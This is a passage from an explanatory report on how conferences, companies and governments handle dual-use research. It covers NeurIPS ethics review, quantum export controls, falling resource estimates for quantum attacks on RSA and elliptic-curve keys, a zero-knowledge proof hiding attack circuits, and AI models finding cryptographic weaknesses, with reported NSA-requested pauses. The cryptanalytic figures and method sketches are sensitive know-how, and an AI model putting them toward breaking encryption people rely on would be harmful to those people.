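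### Which papers get flagged

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and expanded the ethics review. It began sending every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including those likely to be rejected on technical grounds, because the organisers wanted to educate authors more than police them. The figures below are for the main track, which takes most submissions.

| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Share |
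|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |

Very few of the ethics flags in 2021 changed a decision. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the conference attached ethical conditions to its acceptance of eight papers, and the authors met them all. It rejected one main-track paper because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time.

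Whether a paper got an ethics review at all depended heavily on who happened to read it. As part of a wider experiment that year, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If each had chosen at random, the expected overlap would have been:

23 × 22 ÷ 882 ≈ 0.6 papers

The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but the second committee flagged only about one in eight of the papers flagged by the first. Some reviewers flagged papers simply because the results were badly presented. Others missed papers that used datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons. The organisers later found these papers with a keyword search.

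The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. For about a quarter of the papers that two of them read, one found an ethical problem and the other found none.

In 2022 the conference invited 328 people to be ethics reviewers and released the first draft of a code of ethics (NeurIPS, 2022). The following year's organisers welcomed a fall in the share of flagged papers, from 4.4 to 3.8 per cent across all tracks, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously (NeurIPS, 2023). They may have been right, but most of the fall came from the small track for new datasets, and when flagging is this inconsistent, the rate may reflect the habits of reviewers as much as those of authors.

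*Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), from the language technology conference NAACL, says that a program committee is not the best group to check ethical standards, and that most of the checking should happen before authors submit a paper. By the time a reviewer sees the work, the authors have collected the data and run the experiments. American officials drew much the same lesson from the dispute over redacting the flu papers.

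### The conference's rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) has one rule that comes close to a red line. It does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it makes no exception for useful results. But the rule depends on the authors' main purpose, so a method for recognising objects from the air could probably be accepted as general computer vision research, however an army later used it.

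Most of the code is more flexible. If a model carries a high risk of misuse, its authors should release it with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. Authors who find a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. The code also expects every paper to contain enough information for others to reproduce the results. This can conflict with holding a dangerous model back, although authors may describe their code or the computing power they used instead of supplying the model.

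Any reviewer, or any area chair overseeing the reviewers, can flag a paper. Ethics reviewers then comment, and the authors can reply. Ethics reviewers cannot reject papers, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, however good the science is. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) says such rejections are rare and that it invited the affected authors to revise and resubmit. Authors no longer have to include a broader-impact section, but they must still complete the checklist. Answering "no" to a question does not normally lead to rejection.

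### An AI-written paper and its withdrawal

Authors sometimes hold back work that is harmless in itself. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. In 2025 the researchers chose three of the system's papers and submitted them unedited to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another major AI conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

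One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The bar was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference.

Yamada and colleagues withdrew the paper anyway. They had decided before submitting that they would withdraw all three papers whatever the reviewers thought, because the field had no agreed standards for disclosing or evaluating such work and they did not want to set a precedent. They had also obtained permission from ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board. Their restraint was more convincing because they had committed to it before a good score could change their minds. However, they gave up only the workshop's endorsement, since they printed the whole paper in the supplement to their own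 article.

Conferences have since begun to write the missing rules. NeurIPS does not let an AI system be an author, but authors in its main track may use one if they take responsibility for the result. For position papers, which argue for an opinion, NeurIPS required in 2026 that people write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes.

The organisers of that track ran all the submissions through a commercial detector. NeurIPS (2026) reports that they rejected 178 papers, 18 per cent of the total, without review. For another 123, they asked for evidence, such as earlier drafts, that a person had developed the argument. By comparison, the main track rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021. A rule about who wrote the text seems much easier to enforce than one about harm to society, because software can screen every paper for it. The software can make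 mistakes, but it flagged none of the pre-ChatGPT papers the organisers tested it on.

### What a rejection cannot stop

Researchers often post papers on preprint servers, public websites that do not require peer review. NeurIPS allows authors to do this under their own names while it is considering the paper. An ethics reviewer may therefore be judging work that anyone can already download. Authors can also make rejected papers public on the conference's own reviewing site, where the papers are listed as rejected.

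Taking preprints down would be difficult, since the servers are independent and people soon copy popular papers elsewhere. Forbidding preprints would also delay thousands of harmless papers to stop a few harmful ones. A conference can still deny authors its prestige, which is a serious loss for a doctoral student looking for a job but matters much less to a company announcing a product. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 on its own blog, and no journal or conference had a say in whether to release the model.

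A company may also publish nothing, leaving reviewers nothing to flag. This secrecy makes voluntary restraint harder for other laboratories, because they cannot tell whether waiting six months would protect anyone. Before OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether other laboratories were about to publish something similar, and afterwards it mostly could not find out how far attempts to copy the model had got. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended better communication channels between organisations, while accepting that there are legitimate reasons to keep unpublished work private.

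When a company publishes a claim but withholds the details, other people have to take it on trust. Gokaslan and colleagues could not tell whether they had filtered their training text the same way as OpenAI, and their repeated attempts to ask were unsuccessful. Withheld code-breaking results raise the same problem, with more at stake if the claim is wrong.

### Vetted access to a protein study

Managed access lets some outsiders check sensitive work. It failed for the flu papers in 2012 because nobody had a system ready. In 2025, a team from Microsoft and other organisations set one up before publishing a study in *Science* about AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders. The team had consulted government agencies, biosecurity groups and policy experts. Some of them wanted to publish everything so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, and some wanted to hold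 more back.

The paper came out on 2 October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that people who want this material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a non-disclosure clause.

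IBBIS divides the material into tiers by how much harm it could do. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, the middle tiers contain sensitive technical data, and the highest contains the critical software. Someone who wants to check a result might therefore need less access than someone who wants to repeat the whole study.

Microsoft funded the system with an endowment meant to support it permanently. Under the plan, IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to stop. *Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information.

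But few university laboratories could endow a non-profit for every risky paper, and universities tend to reward academics for sharing their code openly. A shared service that vetted each person once for access to many datasets would be cheaper. Solaiman and colleagues suggested something similar for AI models in 2019, after finding that they had to negotiate each partnership separately.

Vetting can also be unfair. A committee can quickly check a professor at a famous university, while a competent researcher at a small institute in a poorer country may have fewer people to vouch for them. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a January 2026 proposal based on interviews with more than 20 experts, calls for stricter checks for riskier tools but also for developers to weigh security against fair access.

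Speed is another difficulty, which *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises for a related proposal to grade biological data by risk. Scientists publicly posted the first genome of the virus in January 2020, and vaccine designers were using it within days. A committee that met once a month would have been a serious obstacle, so any scheme that covers data on new viruses needs an emergency procedure.

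### A conference that advises governments

NeurIPS might have more effect on risky research by informing the governments that can regulate it. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that researchers produce plenty of evidence about AI and that the International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, already gathers it, but that scientists lack an established way to work out what they agree on. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS suits the job because it attracts researchers from across the field and has a strong reputation. He considers the international AI summits too political and thinks scientists are not at the centre of them.

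His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and record dissent. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

Bommasani proposes starting with small trials, such as a standing working group, a special track for papers, or debates with audience surveys. These could examine which tests of an AI model are reliable and what should bring a model under regulation. President Biden's executive order on AI used the amount of computation in a model's training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but researchers disagree about whether that is a good measure of danger.

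Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is not the conference's business. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers and has often widened its scope. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists once did too, and that people who disagree about the biggest risks may still agree on how to measure them.

Bommasani is probably right about measurement, but two other problems are harder. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has an interest in how governments regulate it. He thinks the conference can manage this through conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Seeking consensus can also push extreme possibilities out of a report, as he acknowledges critics have said of the IPCC. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which are also the strongest reason for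 having red lines, so a consensus process that left them out would be of little use for deciding where those lines should go.

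## Quantum computing, where governments control exports and authors decide what to publish

A laboratory that withholds an AI model cannot stop others from building a similar one. Governments have more control over quantum computers, which are large, delicate machines that customs officers can stop at a border. In September 2024 the United States began requiring licences to export the more advanced ones. The rule does not cover published research, and scientists openly estimate how large a quantum computer would have to be to break common encryption. In March 2026 a team led by Google broke with this practice and withheld the details of an attack. Another researcher worked out a similar method within about two months.

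### The American rule and its allies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American controls on commercial exports, issued the rule on 6 September 2024. It covers quantum computers and the components, materials, software and technology used to develop or maintain them, according to Orrick's *U.S. Joins Allies to Impose Export Controls on Quantum Computing* (2024). Many quantum computers work only near absolute zero, so the rule also covers powerful refrigerators. EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* describes one controlled type, which can stay within a tenth of a degree of absolute zero for more than 48 hours.

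Countries usually agree on such lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty governments that decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block a proposal. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Takes New Approach for Export Controls on Quantum Computing* describes a new "plurilateral" method, in which like-minded countries write the same controls into their own laws. By the time the American rule appeared, Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada had adopted matching limits. The rule created an exception for trade with countries that have equivalent controls, according to JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing*. In November 2025 the European Union added quantum computers to its common export list, so the controls no longer depended on each member country acting alone.

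The limits combine the number of working physical qubits with the error rate of the C-NOT gate, a basic operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of another. A small machine needs a licence only if its error rate is very low, while a large one needs a licence even at a higher error rate.

| Working qubits | Licence needed if the C-NOT error rate is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or lower |
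| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or lower |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or lower |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or lower |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or lower |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or lower |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or lower |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

For example, a machine with 98 qubits and an error rate of 0.08 per cent does not need an export licence under these limits, because a machine of that size needs one only if its error rate is 0.01 per cent or lower. With two more qubits and the same error rate, it would need a licence. In November 2025, the company Quantinuum announced a machine with roughly the specifications of the 98-qubit example.

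### Why 34 qubits?

Governments have barely explained these numbers. When the magazine New Scientist asked in 2024 why so many countries had chosen the same ones, the French embassy in London said the limits marked machines likely to pose a cyber risk and came from scientific analysis and years of negotiation. It would not say who had done the analysis or whether anyone would publish it.

Christopher Monroe, a physicist who co-founded the quantum computing company IonQ, told the magazine that he had no idea who had chosen the numbers. He guessed that 34 qubits might be about the point where ordinary computers struggle to simulate a quantum one. His guess roughly fits the memory a simulation needs. A full description of 34 qubits takes 2^34 numbers, or about 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. A large server can hold that, but every extra qubit doubles the total, and 50 qubits would take about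 18 million gigabytes. Monroe added that a machine isn't necessarily useful just because nobody can simulate it.

A machine with a few dozen qubits could not break a bank's encryption, which would take at least about 10,000 physical qubits on the most optimistic recent estimates. The export limits make more sense as an attempt to keep rivals from acquiring the technology early. They also do not account for how fast a machine runs or which of its qubits can interact, although these can change the number of qubits needed for an attack more than tenfold. British embryo law has a similar problem with stem-cell models, whose age in days may be a poor guide to their development. Exporters can easily apply a fixed number, but governments will have to revise this one as designs change, and outsiders cannot help much while governments keep their reasoning secret.

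### Foreign researchers in American laboratories

American export law also applies inside the country. If a laboratory shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. Strict enforcement would have disrupted quantum research, because many scientists in the field come from abroad.

The 2024 rule mostly avoided this by giving laboratories a general licence to share controlled quantum technology with researchers from countries such as China, as long as they reported it. The legal publisher Mondaq expected the rule to have limited immediate impact on deemed exports. BIS asked for comments on this part in particular by 5 November 2024, according to *Department of Commerce Releases Export Controls on Quantum Technologies* (2024). Basic research that scientists intend to publish is generally exempt anyway. A physicist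 therefore needs no licence to publish a better way to attack encryption, even if exporting the machine that would run it requires one.

### How large a machine would break RSA?

Physical qubits make errors far too often for a long calculation. Engineers plan to combine many of them, often hundreds, into one logical qubit, whose errors the machine can detect and correct. To estimate the resources an attack would take, researchers count the logical qubits and operations it needs, then work out how many physical qubits would provide them.

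*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common size. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to fewer than a million without assuming better hardware. Both estimates assume a flat grid of qubits that interact only with their neighbours and make one error in every thousand operations.

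Part of the saving came from a method that three French researchers published in 2024. Factoring an RSA key involves multiplying very large numbers, which would normally take many qubits. The new method keeps only the remainders after division by small primes. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) gives a small example. The product of 9 and 11 is 99, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13 and a remainder of 14 when divided by 17. No other positive number below 13 × 17 = 221 leaves both remainders, so together they identify the product. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders one at a time, reusing the same qubits for each.

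Breaking a real key this way takes thousands of primes, so the method saves qubits but requires more computation. The French version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long an attack takes. Gidney cut that number by more than a hundredfold.

Several estimates assume different hardware from Gidney's. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses a denser form of error correction that requires links between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses atoms that lasers can move during the calculation. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a type of qubit that rarely suffers one of the two usual kinds of error. Sharma and Lau kept Gidney's hardware assumptions and improved the calculation.

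| Estimate for a 2,048-bit RSA key | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days |

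The lowest figure in the table depends on hardware that nobody has built. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the quantum computing company Alice & Bob, assume qubits that go about a hundred years without one kind of error. Even two months would be far longer than anyone has measured. If the qubits lasted about an hour, the estimate would double to roughly 45,000. Cain and colleagues also describe versions of the atomic design with 11,000 to 14,000 qubits, but these would take far longer than 97 days. Nobody has built the hardware for the atomic design either. Experimenters have trapped about 6,100 atoms in one array, but had not yet computed with an array that large when Cain and colleagues wrote.

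AI is also speeding up this work. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a search guided by language models that produced circuits needing fewer resources. Sharma and Lau drew on its techniques.

The estimate fell from 20 million qubits to one million because of better methods, which Google and others published in full. This research is clearly dual-use. A bank can see from the lower estimate that it has less time to replace its encryption, but an attacker can use the paper that justifies the estimate to learn how to break that encryption with a smaller machine.

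### A result with its method hidden

Elliptic-curve cryptography is the main alternative to RSA. A public key is a point on a curve, which the owner calculates by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. An ordinary computer can't practically work backwards to the secret number, which is the private key. The keys are much shorter than RSA keys, so a smaller quantum computer could break them. Bitcoin and Ethereum use this method to authorise payments, and a thief who recovered a private key could usually spend the owner's money irreversibly.

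*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break such a key. If the machine did half the work in advance, the rest would take about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so an attacker might be able to intercept a payment before it is recorded.

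The team, mostly from Google, had published its earlier attack circuits, the step-by-step instructions a quantum computer would follow, but kept the new ones secret. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), team member Craig Gidney recalls pushback against publishing. He thinks a code-breaking quantum computer is unlikely to exist within years but puts the chance above 10 per cent. If one did arrive that soon, some companies could have too little time to change their encryption. According to Babbush and Neven's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026), the team also consulted the US government.

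An estimate without its method would normally have to be taken on trust, which is a particular problem for cryptocurrencies because a false alarm could itself cause losses. The team's solution was a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why. It worked as follows:

1. The team wrote and published a program that tests a circuit for adding two points on the curve, the most expensive step in the attack.
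2. The program used the secret circuit's own data to generate 9,024 test additions, so that the team could not simply pick easy ones.
3. It simulated the circuit on each test, checked the answers and counted the qubits and Toffoli gates.
4. Special software produced a short mathematical proof that the program had run correctly and the circuit had passed.
5. The team published the proof with a digital fingerprint of the circuit, and anyone could check it.

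A circuit that failed on more than 1 per cent of inputs would have almost no chance of passing every test:

0.99^9,024 ≈ 1 in 2^130

Readers could therefore verify that the team had a circuit of the stated size that almost always gave the right answer, but they could not see how it was arranged or why it needed fewer resources than earlier circuits. One version used at most 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

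The proof covered only this step, but the cost of the full attack follows from known methods. The attack uses 28 point additions, each of which also looks up points in a table at a cost of 3 × 2^16 gates:

28 × (2,100,000 + 3 × 2^16) ≈ 64 million Toffoli gates

This is consistent with the team's published limit of 70 million. The team's figure of 500,000 physical qubits also depends on assumptions about error correction, which the proof did not test.

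### The secret lasts two months

Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, praised the team for thinking carefully about a disclosure problem with no good precedent. On 17 April, however, the security firm Trail of Bits published its own proof, which passed Google's original checker and appeared to show a circuit with no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that its engineer had exploited bugs in the checking program. One let the circuit perform Toffoli gates without the program counting them, and another let it erase qubits in a way that no quantum computer could. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but readers who cannot see a circuit still have to trust that the software checking it has no such bugs.

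On 1 June, Gidney congratulated the French researcher André Schrottenloher on matching the hidden circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gives a circuit with 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million Toffoli gates, slightly more qubits and slightly fewer gates than Google's. Gidney had not expected the circuits to stay secret through the year. Google researchers had described the key multiplication technique in a paper on another subject only months before they announced the hidden circuits.

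Gidney's conclusion was "We should just publish openly." He gives three reasons:

- Announcing a secret attracts people who want to uncover it.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find.
- A proof also identifies the people whom a criminal or government might force to reveal the method.

An open contest soon provided evidence for the first reason. ECDSA.Fail, which Gidney says was a direct result of Google's paper, invited people and AI agents to improve the same step. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports more than a hundred participants. By 26 July the best entry's score, its qubits multiplied by its Toffoli gates, was less than half that of Google's circuit. The contest set a slightly easier task, but a version adapted for the real attack still used only 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both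 *ECDSA.Fail* and the paper that kept the circuit secret.

Long and colleagues published their circuits to help others check the risk and replace vulnerable encryption in time. They note that the circuits omit error correction and are not a working attack. Babbush and Neven had urged other teams to adopt zero-knowledge proofs, but Schrottenloher and Pappalardo and colleagues also published their designs. A state-funded group in China did the same, and the design in its *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) uses even fewer qubits.

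This was a poor test of secrecy in general, because the team had already published a strong clue. A method with no published precursor might stay hidden for longer. But hiding this one in 2026 had little benefit, since nobody had a machine that could run it. The estimate, which the team did publish, may be more useful than the method to a government deciding whether to build such a machine.

### Red lines or faster replacement?

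Babbush and colleagues compare their decision to how security researchers handle software flaws. Those researchers usually tell the manufacturer and wait, often for a few months, before publishing. This works because the manufacturer can fix the flaw. Elliptic-curve keys have no single manufacturer, and replacing them everywhere will take years. The team argues that a flaw so hard to fix justifies a longer delay. They note that even Scott Aaronson, a prominent quantum computing researcher, had recently argued at different times for complete secrecy and for complete openness.

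A red line might forbid publishing improved quantum attacks or building a machine large enough to run them. A ban on building the machine would also block useful work, because a machine that can break RSA could probably simulate molecules for chemistry as well. Nobody could tell from the hardware which use was intended. A ban on using the machine to steal money or read private messages would be easier to justify, and much of that is already illegal.

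Replacing the encryption removes most of the danger without limiting research. The US standards agency has approved post-quantum methods. Long and colleagues report that it has also proposed phasing out many older public-key methods after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. Under federal guidance, sensitive government systems should change their digital signatures by 2031. Google has set a target of 2029.

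Replacing vulnerable cryptography faster cannot protect messages that eavesdroppers have already stored, or accounts that nobody updates. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are in dormant accounts that quantum computers could attack, and many of the owners cannot move the money because they have lost their keys. They suggest that governments could license companies to recover such coins, much as governments regulate the salvage of sunken treasure. Delaying the first large quantum computer would help in both cases, but only if every country capable of building one agreed to the delay.

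A ban on publishing quantum attacks could also make post-quantum encryption, the replacement for current methods, less safe. People trust it because researchers have tried to break it and failed. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore want as much work on attacking the new methods as on attacking the old ones. If researchers had to keep such attacks secret, a bank would find it much harder to tell whether anyone had found a weakness. For now, a deadline for replacing old encryption seems more useful than a red line on research into breaking it.

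### Who gets to use the machines

Most proposals for governing quantum computing are less restrictive than a red line. In 2022 the World Economic Forum published voluntary governance principles for quantum computing, based on values such as accountability, inclusiveness and avoiding harm. They encourage developers to prepare for the threat to encryption and to widen access to hardware, but they do not rule out any research.

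GESDA, whose 2023 panel asked who should draw red lines, also founded the Open Quantum Institute, now based at the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva. The institute is mainly concerned that a few rich countries and companies will control quantum computing. It helps researchers, including those in poorer countries, develop applications related to the UN's development goals, such as health and food production, and try them on quantum computers.

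Export controls could make that harder, since a university in a country without equivalent rules may need a licence to import a quantum computer or its parts. But the university can often use one over the internet without a licence, because American rules have generally not treated remote use of a computer as an export of it. Remote use also gives the company running the machine a chance to see who is using it.

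## Code-breaking research and the US National Security Agency, 1977 to 2026

American export rules let a physicist publish a better way to attack encryption, but in the late 1970s it was unclear whether a mathematician could publish research on codes at all. The National Security Agency (NSA), which decodes foreign communications and protects the American government's own, had worked in secret with hardly any outside competition until university researchers invented public-key encryption. Foreign governments could use it to send messages the agency couldn't read. In 2026, after AI models had begun to find weaknesses in encryption that people rely on every day, the NSA reportedly asked three companies to pause the research.

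### The first dispute

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that published much of the new research on encryption. American law treated encryption as a weapon, and Meyer warned that researchers might need an export licence to publish papers on it or discuss them at international meetings. He wrote as a member of the society and did not mention that he worked for NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that the agency had not told him to write.

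Stanford University took the warning seriously. Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key encryption, was going to a conference that October with two of his students. The university's lawyers advised him to present the students' papers himself, since a professor could better withstand a long court case, but the government prosecuted nobody.

NSA officials also told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much academic work on codes, that the law gave NSA control over the subject. NSF found no such law but agreed to let NSA review grant proposals. In 1980 NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of the three inventors of RSA, that it would not fund the cryptographic part of his project, and NSA offered to pay for it instead. Adleman objected because he feared NSA would then want a say in what he published. After the press reported the dispute, NSF said it would continue to fund cryptography.

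Admiral Bobby Inman, who became NSA's director in 1977, defended the agency in public, which was unusual for the head of a secret organisation. In a 1979 speech he argued that openly publishing research on codes could help foreign governments protect their messages and could expose weaknesses in American codes. Inman worried that the government had too little power over private research on codes, though some people thought it had too much. He suggested legal limits like those on atomic research.

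At NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and NSA's lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended voluntary prepublication review, in which NSA could ask authors for changes but not require them.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was the only member to dissent. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device, making it a crime to discuss the invention, but lifted the order after protests. Davida argued that businesses and ordinary people needed good encryption and that review would discourage researchers from working on it. He wrote that if NSA wanted to keep its lead, it should do so by staying ahead of everyone else.

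Researchers sent papers to the agency over the following years, and it asked for changes to only a few. Perhaps academic work seldom threatened national security, or perhaps researchers never submitted the most sensitive papers. NSA had little power over anyone who refused, because a mathematician needed only a pencil, a library and a modest computer for such research.

### From fundamental research to software

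President Ronald Reagan settled part of the question in September 1985 with a directive, NSDD-189. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Its products were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Officials could keep work secret by classifying it, but the directive left little room for the partial publication that the government later wanted for the flu papers.

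NSDD-189 covers federally funded research and does not override other laws. It therefore gives little protection to an AI company that funds its own mathematical research and has no plans to publish it.

The government continued to treat encryption software as a weapon into the 1990s, so American companies generally had to sell weaker versions abroad. From 1993 the Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, but hardly anyone wanted it. The chip would have encrypted telephone calls while allowing officials with legal authority to obtain the key.

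Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled the following year that computer code was speech protected by the Constitution. In 1999 an appeal court agreed that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication. The court then withdrew its decision in order to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. The lawsuit had helped to defeat the controls, but it never produced a final ruling that they were unconstitutional.

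The 1990s rules restricted the tools that protect messages. Foreign programmers could write those tools too, and online shops needed them, so the controls mostly hurt American software companies and their customers. People often cite this episode as proof that governments cannot control cryptography, but a new way to break encryption is different, because publishing it before people can replace the encryption leaves them exposed.

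### An attack on a scheme nobody used

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that it had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard, and the scheme had survived two years of expert review.

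According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a version of Claude called Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One researcher guided it, mostly with advice on managing the project, and that researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps fell from 2^64 to 2^38:

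2^64 ÷ 2^38 = 2^26 ≈ 67 million

The attack therefore took about 67 million times less computation than people had expected. Larger versions were still impractical to break. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the lost strength, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Its designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported.

Nobody had put HAWK into use, so disclosure was simple. Anthropic told the designers in June, shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners, then published the method in full. It also worked with academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin on public tests of how well AI models break codes. So in July the company was encouraging outsiders to study the subject.

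In the same announcement, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems. It thought the answer would need input from universities, governments and industry.

### Weaknesses in encryption already in use

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet in recent months. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public, and the companies had reported them promptly to the government.

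VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private conversations had gone on since the summer. VandeHei, who does not name his sources, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This account is more alarming than the joint statement but compatible with it, because the statement describes what the companies had found, while VandeHei also describes what they thought they might find next.

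Separate research that Anthropic released on 30 November confused matters. It concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic had first shown the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers, and it said the results had no practical consequences for existing systems. The joint statement confirms that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this research. A bank could otherwise have drawn the dangerous conclusion that the weaknesses were in the new standards, and delayed adopting them.

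### The reported pauses

Two unnamed people told Reuters that all three companies had stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Their account, the most detailed one of the pauses, appears in the Reuters story that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| Company | Reported pause | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since October 2026 | One of the two unnamed people |
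| Google | Near standstill from November 2026 | Both unnamed people |
| OpenAI | Recent, by the end of November 2026 | An earlier report in The Information |

The New York Times had already reported on 3 December that the NSA was behind the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its sources, also unnamed, said the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei likewise reports a request from the Trump administration but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

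Reports from several news organisations make the pause more credible, but the organisations may have spoken to the same people. No company has publicly confirmed a pause at NSA's request. The joint statement does not mention one, and says in the present tense that the companies test their models' code-breaking abilities before release. That could refer to testing by the small approved team, or the pause could be narrower than the reports suggest.

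NSA had not answered Reuters's questions, but on 8 December it disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Its claim about AI could be true even if it had asked for a pause in code-breaking research alone, since AI companies do a great deal of other research. Some of the code-breaking research has probably stopped, and NSA probably had a part in that decision, but exactly what it asked for is uncertain.

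The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 said publicly which experiments their pause covered and what would end it, but nobody has done so for the cryptography pause.

### Warnings without details

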